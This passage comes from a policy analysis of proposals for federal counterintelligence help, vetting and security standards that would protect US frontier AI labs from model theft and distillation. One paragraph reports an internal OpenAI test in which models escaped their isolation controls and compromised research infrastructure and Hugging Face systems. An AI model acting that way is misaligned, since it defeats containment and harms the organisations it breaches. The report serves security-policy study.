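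He saw that early access would give thieves a new opening. He called the frontier model "a strategic asset" that spies might try to steal, sabotage or distill, and cited reports that outsiders had already accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor's systems. He therefore wanted agencies to use the models only in secure environments. Depending on the mission, these might be the lab's own servers, a classified network or computers that the government controls.

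King also wanted to limit access at first to vetted teams in places such as CISA, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the FBI's cyber units. He argued that opening the models to the whole government would needlessly expose them to theft. His vetting would cover federal employees who handle a company's model, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted to vet the company's own researchers. King proposed no new security duties for the labs, and he warned against responding to advances in AI hacking with strict licensing.

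King gave technical help on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Its sponsors introduced the bill on April 15, 2026 to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the key technical features of closed American models, according to the U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would have the government assess these extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and impose sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. None of these steps would make American labs change their own security, and they would do little about undetected spies.

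### Crovitz: report the break-ins first

Requests from outside FAI deal more directly with theft. Crovitz (2025), in the December 29 Washington Post op-ed *China is using American AI against the U.S*, began with Chinese officials who use American models. One person linked to China's security services asked ChatGPT to plan a system for tracking Uyghurs, and OpenAI banned the user. In another case, Chinese state hackers used Claude to attack Western companies, banks and government agencies.

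Crovitz first asked Washington to require every American lab to ban hostile governments from using its models for malicious purposes, and to report apparent attempts to break that ban. OpenAI and Anthropic already did both voluntarily, and the public knew about these cases only because the companies reported them. A legal requirement would mainly affect labs that monitor misuse less carefully or disclose less.

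He expected that governments shut out in this way would try to steal the models, so he also asked for high security standards at large developers. These would prepare every frontier lab for a determined attempt by a foreign state to take its weights. He was open to Congress passing a law, agencies making security a condition of buying AI products, or officials pressing the companies in private. A purchasing condition does not bind a lab that can do without federal customers, and private pressure works only while the officials care about the issue.

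Crovitz thought the first rule should require labs to report cybersecurity incidents and serious attempts at misuse to CAISI, CISA or the NSA's AI Security Center. His model was the Pentagon's rule that gives defense contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident affecting sensitive military information. He argued that such a duty would burden the companies very little and would show policymakers how serious the problem was.

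The burden of a reporting duty would depend on what counted as an incident. Defense contractors have to report intrusions into their systems, which are fairly distinct events, whereas a lab with hundreds of millions of users sees attempted misuse all day. Contractors also agreed to the rule by signing a contract, so extending it to labs without defense contracts would probably take a new law. Still, a reporting duty would provide better evidence about thefts, because a lab can currently keep quiet about one that doesn't trigger an existing disclosure law.

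### Mahmood and the America First Policy Institute

In March 2026 Crovitz, Mahmood and their colleague Cole Salvador published the America First Policy Institute study on AI readiness, most of which concerns how the government hires technical staff and buys AI. They wanted CAISI to become the industry's "front door" in Washington. A lab whose models were being distilled could go to CAISI, which would bring in the intelligence agencies. They observed that these agencies may monitor and disrupt foreign attackers but have little regular contact with the companies. CAISI would also share information with industry about who is attacking and how, and help labs set up programs to detect disloyal employees. In return, labs could choose to send CAISI confidential reports about where AI was heading.

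CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees at the time and had received $30 million since its founding. The authors asked Congress for $50 million to $100 million a year, and King at FAI has recommended a similar sum. Even with that money, the center would need people who know how to run a counterintelligence program, because most of its staff are engineers and machine learning experts.

The study also calls for hardened data centers. They would run AI on the government's most sensitive information, hold at least 100,000 advanced chips, and resist intrusion by the most capable foreign states. Private cloud companies would help build them, perhaps in as little as 18 months. The government has very little of this capacity. In 2025, a military Central Command official boasted about acquiring 28 such chips for classified work. The labs would not move their research into these buildings, though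 the study expresses hope that companies might later copy the design.

On April 16, 2026, Mahmood made a tougher set of requests to the House committee on competition with China. The most important was for compulsory security standards. The defense authorization act for 2026 already required the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. Mahmood objected that the Pentagon had not published the framework, that the law set no deadline, and that the standards would bind only companies with Pentagon contracts. He suggested that Congress demand the standards within months and let the Pentagon apply them to every large American developer.

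Mahmood noted that some frontier labs no longer sold to the Pentagon, citing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk in March. Without a change in the law, a lab that fell out with the military would escape its security rules. But his proposal would give the Pentagon authority over the internal security of a company with which it was in open dispute, and he suggested no limits on how it might use that authority. He could have proposed giving the job to CAISI, which has agreements with several labs and no such dispute, though it has no experience of enforcement.

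Mahmood left the content of the standards to the Pentagon, though he thought they could include strong requirements to report attempted breaches by hostile states. A lab that has just discovered an intruder often doesn't know who sent them, so such a rule would work better if it covered all serious intrusions and left the government to work out who was behind them.

In his testimony, Mahmood also proposes that the NSA's AI Security Center lead a task force against distillation, together with CAISI, other intelligence offices, the companies and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, a new office that studies how adversaries use technology. The task force would share good defensive practices and threat intelligence. The NSA would also stage mock attacks on the labs, simulating both hackers and corrupt insiders and covering everything from collecting training data to storing weights.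 The exercises would be entirely voluntary. The labs with the weakest security have the most reason to decline, so Mahmood would need his compulsory standards to reach them.

Mahmood also asked Congress to protect lab employees who report security weaknesses. Some researchers say their companies discouraged them from telling policymakers about major vulnerabilities, and severance and confidentiality agreements have kept others quiet. In a companion paper published the same day, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) cited reports linking Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI to concerns he had raised about the company's security. Whistleblower protection is the cheapest of Mahmood's proposals, and the government might learn more from it than from a reporting duty, since employees may reveal weaknesses that their company has not recognized. His proposal does not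 cover employees who report dangers other than security weaknesses.

Mahmood's last requests were for better information. He wanted the Director of National Intelligence to prepare a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal joint judgment, on Chinese AI, examining how far the Chinese state supports the theft and how much each kind of theft helps. Elsewhere in his testimony he wrote of a state-backed campaign, but here he conceded that the extent of state support was partly unknown. He deserves credit for requesting an estimate that might well weaken his case.

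Mahmood presented all this as what Congress "could" do because AFPI, as a charity, does not support specific legislation. He did not ask for federal background checks or clearances, although he described insiders as one of the two most serious routes for theft. He told the committee that about 38 percent of top AI researchers at American labs and research institutions took their first degrees in China, and that most of these were probably Chinese nationals. In the paper he wrote of a "tremendous insider threat posed by unvetted foreign nationals." Perhaps he expected the Pentagon's standards to address this threat, since he thought they could strengthen the companies' own insider-threat programs.

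### Feith's compact

Feith made the fullest request for counterintelligence help in his July 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee. He proposed a lasting "security compact" between the government and the frontier labs. The government would share classified information about threats, help with investigations and vetting, and coordinate quickly with the labs when something went wrong. The labs would meet "serious standards" for controlling access to their most sensitive systems, monitoring activity, checking suppliers and responding to incidents.

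Feith divided the threats into hacking, insiders and distillation, and asked for different measures against each. To stop hackers, he wanted the labs to build layers of protection that extended to their contractors and cloud providers, and the government to share what it knew. To stop distillation, he wanted companies to check customers' identities more strictly, limit heavy use, watch for coordinated activity through resellers and cut off offenders quickly. He wanted the government to share intelligence and impose consequences on foreign states that supported distillation.

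Feith's proposals on insiders were more cautious than Mahmood's. He wanted security staff to look at who has privileged access, how they behave, and whether they have undisclosed affiliations, while protecting civil liberties and openness. He did not mention the share of researchers who came from China. He cited Linwei Ding's case as a warning. Feith spoke before the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions, but the ruling hardly affects his point, because the measures he listed are aimed at undisclosed outside work and unusual copying of files, whoever the employee means to benefit.

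Feith also asked the intelligence agencies to lead a formal mission with the FBI and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. It would identify which private companies had become important enough to attract foreign spies and how China was trying to reach them. Each targeted company would get a named counterintelligence contact, voluntary security assessments and advice on foreign investors. He thought founders would cooperate only if the help was worth having when they called. He also asked that counterintelligence be part of any federal rules for frontier AI, so that Congress would not write safety rules first and add security later.

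The compact is least developed on enforcement. Feith did not say who would write the standards, who would check that labs met them, or whether the government would withdraw its help from a lab that ignored them. The word "compact" suggests an agreement, and if the labs' obligations depended on accepting classified information or contracts, as they would for smaller companies, a lab could avoid them by refusing the help. He also did not mention security clearances, although at least a few employees at each lab would need them to receive classified warnings from the government.

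### How the requests compare

The writers disagree most sharply about who should inform whom. Hammond and Crovitz want the labs to tell the government more, while Feith mainly wants the government to tell the labs more. The AFPI writers ask for both, though only Mahmood would make any of the labs' reports compulsory. A lab would probably welcome Feith's proposal and resist Hammond's, but the two depend on each other to some extent, because an agency can give useful warnings only if it knows what a lab has that is worth stealing.

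Only two of the proposals include federal vetting of lab employees. Aschenbrenner would require it, and Feith would offer it as a service. Only Aschenbrenner asked for hardened facilities for the labs' own research. The other writers who mention secure facilities want them for the government's work.

| Writer | Counterintelligence support | Vetting or clearances | Intelligence sharing | Hardened facilities | Duties on labs |
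|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FAI** | | | | | |
| Hammond, Foundation for American Innovation, 2025 | FBI and intelligence officials help run a center that monitors AI | None | Labs inform the government under compulsion | Secure data centers for the Defense Department | Answer information requests; disclose leading models |
| King, Foundation for American Innovation, 2026 | None | Vetted federal users of early models | None | Secure environments for federal use of models | None; opposes strict licensing |
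| **Allies** | | | | | |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness, 2024 | Constant NSA testing of defenses | Clearances, intense vetting and integrity tests | NSA expertise | Isolated data centers and SCIFs for researchers | Strict controls on staff, code and outside software |
| Crovitz, 2025 | None | None | Labs report to federal agencies | None | Report incidents; bar hostile regimes; meet security standards |
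| Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, America First Policy Institute, 2026 | Help with insider threat programs | None | Threat intelligence for labs; voluntary reports from them | Secure data centers for government use | None |
| Mahmood, 2026 | NSA task force on distillation; voluntary mock attacks | None | Threat intelligence through the task force | None, though Pentagon standards would cover physical security | Pentagon standards for all large developers; breach reports; no retaliation against whistleblowers |
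| Feith, 2026 | Federal counterintelligence mission; help with investigations | Federal help with vetting | Classified warnings for labs | None | Standards for access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response |

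## Why do they say protecting the labs is the state's job?

Writers who usually want Washington to leave companies alone have to explain why it should help guard some of the best-funded businesses in the country. They offer four arguments. A company cannot match a foreign intelligence service. Only a government can spy abroad, prosecute spies and punish the country that sent them. National defense is a duty small-government conservatives already accept. A theft would harm the country more than the company, so the company will spend too little on preventing it. Some of these arguments justify far more federal involvement than others.

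### Companies against intelligence services

Feith told the House Intelligence Committee that the labs face states "with capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match." Mahmood called the imbalance an "asymmetric challenge." Aschenbrenner supported this claim in Situational Awareness by listing what governments, or less capable attackers, have already done. They have hacked phones using only the phone number, broken into an atomic weapons program whose computers had no outside connection, and altered Google's source code. He added that state hackers regularly break into Microsoft, and that Russian hackers had recently taken its executives' emails.

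Even the strongest states cannot do this to everyone. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, explained that these states rely on software flaws that nobody else has found. The flaws cost millions of dollars to discover and may stop working once a victim notices them, so a state has to choose its targets. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI. The argument therefore also assumes that China will make the labs a high priority. There is a little evidence of interest, since a Chinese group has been sending personalized phishing emails to OpenAI's staff since at least 2024, according to Mahmood, but such emails are cheap and don't show that OpenAI is a priority.

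RAND grades the protection of model weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5. As Ladish describes it, SL3 should stop fairly well-resourced criminals, SL4 should stop most moderately funded attacks by states, and SL5 should stop the strongest states even when they badly want the weights. In February 2024 he guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. The 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues is usually cited for the claim that labs cannot reach SL5 alone. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the report found that keeping weights from motivated states may be impossible without government help. Aschenbrenner said that it is impossible without that help.

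The security failures on record are much more ordinary. According to the indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, Linwei Ding pasted Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. A lab can pay to stop an employee copying files or a small team of hired hackers without help from the NSA. The argument that protection is the state's job is good for the last and hardest stage, but it doesn't excuse a lab for neglecting the earlier ones, as Aschenbrenner himself accepted.

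### Powers that a company cannot buy

A lab has no legal authority to search a suspect's home, freeze a foreign company's assets, or hack a Chinese ministry to learn whom its hackers will attack next, however much the lab spends. Mahmood told the House committee on competition with China that the NSA is "uniquely positioned" to imitate state attackers because it knows methods that are still classified.

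Prosecution is the clearest example of something companies can't do for themselves. Between about 2013 and 2018, a Chinese intelligence officer named Yanjun Xu ran a campaign to steal aviation secrets from American and French companies. He recruited people inside the firms and coordinated attempts to hack them. A federal jury convicted him in 2021.

But the threat of prison may not deter many thieves. Ding's sentence was less than a year, and a careful spy will expect to go undetected. Mahmood also told the committee that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted Ding's thefts, which seems to conflict with the judge's later ruling.

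Governments can also retaliate. In November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee recommended that Washington share threat information with companies and penalize those who illicitly extract American models' abilities. Ben Am (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, suggested sanctions, visa restrictions and tighter export controls against those behind Chinese influence operations. He also wanted the government to give victimized companies intelligence to help them sue the Chinese firms involved. He was writing about propaganda, but the same methods could work against companies that copy models. Help with lawsuits might particularly appeal to people who distrust regulators, because the companies would decide whether to sue.

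The labs can do some of the remaining work together. On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would share information about Chinese industrial espionage through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft. FDD (2026) called this a strong first step but said further sharing would need more explicit government oversight.

The argument from exclusive powers is the hardest of the four to dispute, because even people who want a minimal state want it to have police and spies. But the FBI and the NSA can already investigate, collect intelligence and warn companies, so the argument only supports asking them to do more of this for the labs. It does not justify security standards or public money for a lab's own defenses.

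### A duty that conservatives already accept

The appeal to national defense has two premises. The first is that even a small government should defend the country, which few people on the American right would deny. The second, that stealing a frontier model is an attack on the country's defenses as well as on a company's property, needs much more support.

Crovitz argued that if American leadership in AI is a "national security imperative," as Trump had declared, then Washington could not tolerate weak security at the labs. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) likewise called lab security a national security responsibility and "not a private business decision." Hammond combined this idea with deregulation in the Foundation for American Innovation's March 2025 comment, *Developing an AI Action Plan*. He opened by asking for AI development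 "unencumbered by unnecessary regulation," then called real-time monitoring of frontier AI a national security imperative. He reconciled the two positions by distinguishing dangers such as help with biological weapons from what he called "AI ethics," which in his view often amounts to making models repeat politically correct opinions.

Feith spoke most directly to conservatives who doubt that the government can do the job. He acknowledged that Americans are skeptical of its competence and tired of ambitious national programs. He called the skepticism justified but said it must not become "strategic paralysis."

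National security is a very broad reason for protecting the labs. Elsewhere in the same comment, Hammond cited it to argue for exempting data centers from environmental laws, including the Endangered Species Act, and to defend the labs' use of copyrighted text for training. Each claim may be right, but a reason that supports all of them cannot explain why the state should guard a lab's secrets while staying out of its other business.

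This argument can also lead to conclusions that most of the tech right would dislike. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, started from the same premise and attacked the administration's light-touch approach. He thought that asking companies to defend themselves against a determined state was "a recipe for failure." Although he is a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, he wanted officials to treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets.

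The state's duty to defend the country also doesn't determine which protections the government should provide and which the labs should provide themselves. For example, the army would defend a steelworks against an invasion, but the owner pays for the locks.

### Why a lab would spend too little

Mahmood made the economic argument in his April paper, which says state-backed Chinese theft is primarily a national security threat "not fully internalized by these companies." In other words, the companies don't bear all of the harm themselves. If a Chinese agency copied a lab's weights, the lab would still have its model and probably most of its customers. Much of the harm from a Chinese military or hacking unit using the copy would fall on other people.

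Some invented figures show how this leads to underspending. Suppose a security measure costs a lab $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to 4 percent. Suppose also that a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and the whole country, including the lab, $20 billion. The expected yearly saving is the loss multiplied by the six-percentage-point fall in the chance of theft.

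| Invented figures | The lab | The whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected saving per year (6% of the loss) | $120 million | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of the measure per year | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net result per year | $180 million worse off | $900 million better off |

The lab declines the measure, which is the right decision on its own accounts. Because the lab makes that decision, the country misses out on a gain of $900 million a year. The measure pays for itself when a theft would cause a loss of more than $5 billion, since 6 percent of $5 billion is $300 million. This kind of underspending happens when a theft would cost the lab less than $5 billion and the country more.

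Labs do have reasons to protect their weights. Anthropic's chief information security officer said in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting them, and Ladish reported that the company's security team had grown from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people in early 2024. Ladish thought commercial incentives might get labs to SL3, and some to SL4, but were very unlikely to get any to SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said he had no well-founded estimate.

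Competition makes the problem worse. Aschenbrenner argued that a measure that slowed research by 10 percent might hurt a lab that adopted it alone, although the country would be better off if every lab did. He was right about the incentive. A careful lab loses customers to faster rivals, but if those rivals are American, the country as a whole hardly loses by it. If every lab had to take the same measure, that loss would mostly disappear. He exaggerated the choice, though, when he compared keeping 90 percent of America's research speed as a national advantage with keeping none because China had instantly stolen everything. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, which would be odd if China were getting everything at once.

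The House chairmen's report recalls a similar case, in which the House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. The carriers saved money, but taxpayers later paid billions of dollars to remove the equipment.

Of the four arguments, only the economic one explains why a lab might not take a security measure it could take itself. It justifies public action, but not any particular kind. In the invented example, the government could pay the lab a little more than $180 million a year, enough to make the measure worth buying for the lab, or it could order the lab to spend the $300 million. Either way, the country would get the same protection and the same $900 million gain. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost under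 a subsidy, while the lab's investors and customers would bear it under a mandate.

In principle, the government could also make the lab liable for the whole $20 billion, so that it would buy the measure unprompted, but few labs could pay that much, and courts cannot award damages for a theft that nobody notices. Ladish pointed out that most of the targets on leaked NSA lists have never appeared in public reports of break-ins. Mahmood concluded that Washington should set minimum standards for all large developers. Arnold, who also wanted strict rules, thought the government should present security spending as a "strategic co-investment" that would strengthen the labs financially. The same argument supports both positions, and the choice between them depends on fairness, what the Treasury can afford, and how much one trusts the officials who would write the rules.

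### How much depends on powerful AI coming soon

The $20 billion national loss in the example reflects a belief that very powerful AI is close. If the loss were only $4 billion, the measure would save the country $240 million a year, less than it cost. Nobody should buy it then, even though the country would still lose twice as much as the lab from a theft. The measure is worth buying only if the national loss is very large, not just larger than the lab's.

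Aschenbrenner thought the stakes were high because of what he expected within a few years. His worst case was the theft of a model that could do an AI researcher's job, which would wipe out any American lead. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave reasonable time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Hammond relied on similar dates. In March 2025 he cited forecasts that AI able to replace much of the work people do at computers might emerge as early as 2026. In July, in the Foundation for American Innovation's response to the Action Plan, he called extremely powerful, autonomous AI "plausible within the next 18 months," or by January 2027, a claim that would be hard to disprove even if such AI did not arrive by then.

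Part of the case doesn't depend on fast AI progress. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney worried about models that labs already use internally before release. Models that can find and exploit software flaws are valuable to a spy agency now, and it might need to run only a few copies. Running a stolen model as an AI researcher on a large scale would take far more chips, and the United States controls about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power while China controls about 14 percent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. But Aschenbrenner argued that China might well build more data centers than the United States because it can add electricity more easily.

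Work on security also has to start early. The RAND researchers suggested that some of the research needed for SL5 could take as long as five years, so a government that waits for proof that powerful AI has arrived will be too late. Even a modest chance that it will come soon can therefore justify acting now. In the case of the invented measure, say a theft would cost the country $20 billion if very powerful AI came soon and $1 billion if it did not. Someone who put the chance of its coming soon at one in four would expect a loss of $5.75 billion and should favor the measure. At one in five, the expected loss is $4.8 billion, just below the break-even point. People can accept this argument without sharing Aschenbrenner's confidence, but someone who thinks powerful AI very unlikely in the next few years has good reason to reject the most expensive measures.

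Harjas accepts the forecast and shares Aschenbrenner's fear that an automated AI researcher could be stolen, but concludes that it makes no sense for America to let the labs advance the frontier until they are secure against states. The tech right wants to protect the labs so that they can go faster. If protection will take years and the danger is close, slowing down is at least as natural a conclusion.

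### Should rich companies pay for their own security?

Some conservatives and industry lobbyists doubt that the state needs to intervene. According to Arnold, they think the labs already have enough reason to act responsibly because they want to avoid both a technical catastrophe and Chinese domination. Taxpayers might also object that companies spending billions on data centers can afford to pay for their own guards.

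The reply works well for help that nobody sells, such as reading Chinese intelligence traffic, which a lab cannot buy however rich it is. It is much weaker for things a lab can buy, such as cameras, isolated computers and security engineers. The gap between private and national loss is a reason to make sure that someone pays for these, and the lab is the obvious candidate because it profits from the model. The best argument for sharing the bill is that SL5 may be too expensive for a lab to fund alone. If Ladish's guess of a third of the budget is anywhere near right, a lab that had to pay it all could fall behind foreign rivals, which would undermine the American lead that the security is meant to protect.

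OpenAI has accepted that the labs should carry some of the burden of security. Its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. The paper followed an internal test of hacking ability in which OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A rule that binds every developer would also keep less careful rivals from undercutting OpenAI.

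Public help might also lead the labs to do less to protect themselves, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab facing a $2 billion loss spends $60 million a year on monitoring that halves the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 5 percent. The monitoring saves the lab an expected $100 million a year, more than it costs. The government then offers free protection that would cut the risk to 4 percent without the monitoring, or to 2 percent with it. The monitoring would now save only $40 million a year, so the lab drops it. Taxpayers have paid to cut the risk from 5 percent to 4, when it would have fallen to 2 if the lab had kept monitoring.

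Feith's answer was to make the labs meet serious standards in return for help, which would work if someone checked that they did. Intelligence sharing should also weaken the labs' own security efforts less than money would. A free guard can replace one that the lab would have hired, but a lab still needs people who can act on a warning that a particular hacking group is attacking cloud accounts.

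### The government's own losses

Washington has a poor record of keeping secrets from China. In the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, Chinese state hackers took about 22 million records and many fingerprints. The records included security clearance forms on which applicants had listed their debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, which is useful information for blackmail. The CIA kept its staff records elsewhere, but Ladish says this backfired. American diplomats who should have had clearances but were missing from the stolen files were probably CIA officers, and the agency had to withdraw some of them from their posts. Federal vetting of the labs' researchers would create more records of this kind to steal.

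China also stole many of the designs for the F-35 fighter. Ladish said the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property alone. The hackers broke into some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used that access to reach others, even though these were defense firms working for the Pentagon and had every reason to protect the plane. Feith reminded the committee that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project.

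Aschenbrenner conceded that the government's record was not perfect but replied that nobody else had the infrastructure, expertise and legal powers to protect secrets of this importance. This may show that a lab needs the government's help, but not that the help would make it safe. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in an interview that most American national security agencies had failed to prevent breaches (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). These agencies do face the most determined attackers, and the public rarely hears of the secrets they keep, though it doesn't hear of all the thefts either.

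Feith replied that if the government lacks the capacity, it should build it. But the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) warned that changed priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had weakened the government's ability to detect and disrupt Chinese theft. Mahmood, who wants the agencies to do more, told Congress they were not yet ready to counter the threat.

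Aschenbrenner's favorite precedent also weakens the idea that secrecy depends on the state. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. Fermi thought the request absurd but eventually agreed. German physicists had made a mistake in their own graphite measurements. With no published results to check them against, they turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive wrong path. A few scientists kept that secret by agreeing among themselves, while Soviet spies got into the vast government project that followed, so the number of people who know a secret may matter as much as who guards it.

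## How would vetting, clearances and intelligence sharing work inside a private lab?

Feith's proposed compact would give the labs classified warnings and help with vetting. Both are hard to deliver, because most lab employees may not read classified reports, and those who are foreign citizens cannot get a clearance. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the problem. It draws on interviews with officials, AI companies and security experts, and on the security rules of industries such as nuclear power and chemicals.

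### From a secret report to a lab's security team

Suppose the NSA is reading a Chinese hacking group's messages and learns that the group is sending fake job offers to engineers at American labs. The NSA cannot simply forward its report to the labs, because if it leaked, the hackers would learn that someone was reading their messages. Mitch and colleagues sketch how a warning about such a phishing campaign could reach the labs.

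An intelligence analyst writes a "tearline", a version of the report that omits how the agency got the information and keeps what a defender can use, such as the emails' sender addresses and the websites they link to. The agency sends the tearline to one lead federal agency, which passes it to each lab's security team. Nobody on the team needs a clearance to read it. The team searches the company's mail records for those addresses, finds out who opened the messages and checks those people's computers for intruders.

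The team then reports back to the lead agency, even if it found nothing. If three labs received the emails and two did not, analysts can start to work out what the hackers want. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the companies' names and sends the results to the intelligence agencies. Labs that found traces of the hackers then receive further details.

A tearline can give a lab signs of an intrusion to search for, but it may leave out the most important fact, such as that the hackers have orders to get into the machines that hold the weights. To learn that, someone at the lab needs a clearance and a secure room, called a SCIF, where they can read the full report. Google already handles classified information, but newer labs may have neither the rooms nor the cleared staff. Anthropic has asked the government to speed up clearances for people in the industry. Even a cleared security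 chief cannot repeat the warning to the uncleared engineers who would have to fix the problem. Clearances therefore help a company decide what to protect and how much to spend, but its engineers still need tearlines to find the intruder.

Labs may need more help judging the threat. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government mostly shares technical details that companies can get themselves, and too few assessments that would guide executives. This is one person's opinion, but it makes economic sense. A lab that puts the yearly chance of a theft at 1 percent will turn down security measures that it would buy if it put the chance at 10 percent, and only the intelligence agencies have much evidence about which figure is closer.

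Mock attacks of the kind Mahmood requested also let agencies use classified intelligence to help a lab without disclosing it. Military teams that stage them build classified reports on foreign hackers into their exercises. The lab learns which of its defenses failed but not which Chinese unit uses the method. Government teams can also run longer tests than commercial teams, whose tests typically last two or three months. A CISA team spent about eight months testing one federal agency.

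Labs may hesitate to give federal hackers access to their research, or worry that any weakness the hackers find will attract regulators. Mitch and colleagues suggest beginning with exercises in which the attackers and the lab's defenders work side by side. The government already offers free security tests to defense contractors and to operators of critical infrastructure, a legal category that covers industries such as energy and water. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported a proposal in August to add AI to that category, with CISA as the lead agency. But CISA's team of mock attackers shrank during the government cuts of early 2025.

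### Where a warning gets stuck

The scheme depends on a lead agency, but companies told Mitch and colleagues that they had so many federal contacts that they were confused about whom to call. The NSA runs an AI Security Center, CISA runs a program that collects and anonymizes incident reports, and the FBI and the Pentagon each have their own channels. Mitch and colleagues did not choose between CISA and the NSA, but thought either might suit intelligence work better than CAISI, the America First Policy Institute's choice for the industry's main point of contact. CISA is used to dealing with private companies, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found in November that the White House had left the agency off its new AI task force.

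The 2025 Action Plan's information-sharing center, which Hammond welcomed, still had no timeline in February 2026, according to a senior CISA official cited by FDD. Mitch and colleagues would support a new center only if the labs clearly wanted one, because companies barely used several sharing platforms that the government had already set up. In a 2019 survey they cite, only 17 percent of security staff who used threat intelligence named an industry sharing center as their main source, and no more than 18 percent named a government program. Too many warnings can also do harm by hiding an important one.

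Getting the lab to reply is probably the hardest step. A company that admits it found hackers on its network gives officials, and possibly the public, a reason to ask what went wrong. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) asked Congress in June for clear guidance on when the government might have to disclose information a company had shared voluntarily. Meserole runs the labs' own Frontier Model Forum, so he was speaking for the companies that would be sharing it.

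The 2015 law under which the labs share information protects them from some lawsuits. A stopgap keeps that protection in force until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Mitch and colleagues also want Congress to state that the law covers AI labs and weaknesses peculiar to AI, such as jailbreaks, because its coverage of these is unclear.

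### What the labs tell one another

The labs have begun sharing information on threats to AI models without waiting for Washington. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to do so, which all six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have joined. It lets them exchange information about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous abilities such as skill at hacking or weapons design. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, but it gives no figures on how much they share or how fast.

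Since April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The Forum suits this work because a payment card or block of IP addresses that looks harmless to Google may match an account that Anthropic has just closed. A small group whose members trust each other can also pass on a warning faster than a federal agency that has to declassify it first.

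The labs' fear of antitrust suits comes partly from a gap in official advice. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust rules, with an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices. FDD notes that cooperation against distillation may involve a lot of user data, which could fall under the exception. A list of suspicious customers and how heavily they use a product would help defenders, but it would also be useful to a competitor's sales department.

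The Forum also does not include some targets, such as xAI, whose Grok was among the models that the September advisory said Chinese companies had distilled. The Forum plans to try sharing information with outside companies, beginning with other frontier developers, and to build channels to governments where needed. In the meantime, hackers and distillers can concentrate on whichever lab receives the least information.

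The labs' system is voluntary, and its managers want to keep it separate from compulsory reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a federal workshop in May, warns officials against rules that would accidentally create a legal duty to report whenever a lab shares a warning. The companies have an interest in avoiding such duties, but the warning is sound. If a lab that told its rivals about a suspicious email had to file a federal report within 72 hours, its lawyers would tell it to share less. Crovitz and Mahmood, who both want mandatory reports of break-ins, could avoid this problem by tying the duty to the break-in itself.

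### Three ways to check an employee

A lab can pay a private company to check any applicant's identity, education, past jobs and criminal record, which usually takes days or weeks. But the company can't search the FBI's files or learn whether a foreign intelligence officer has mentioned the applicant.

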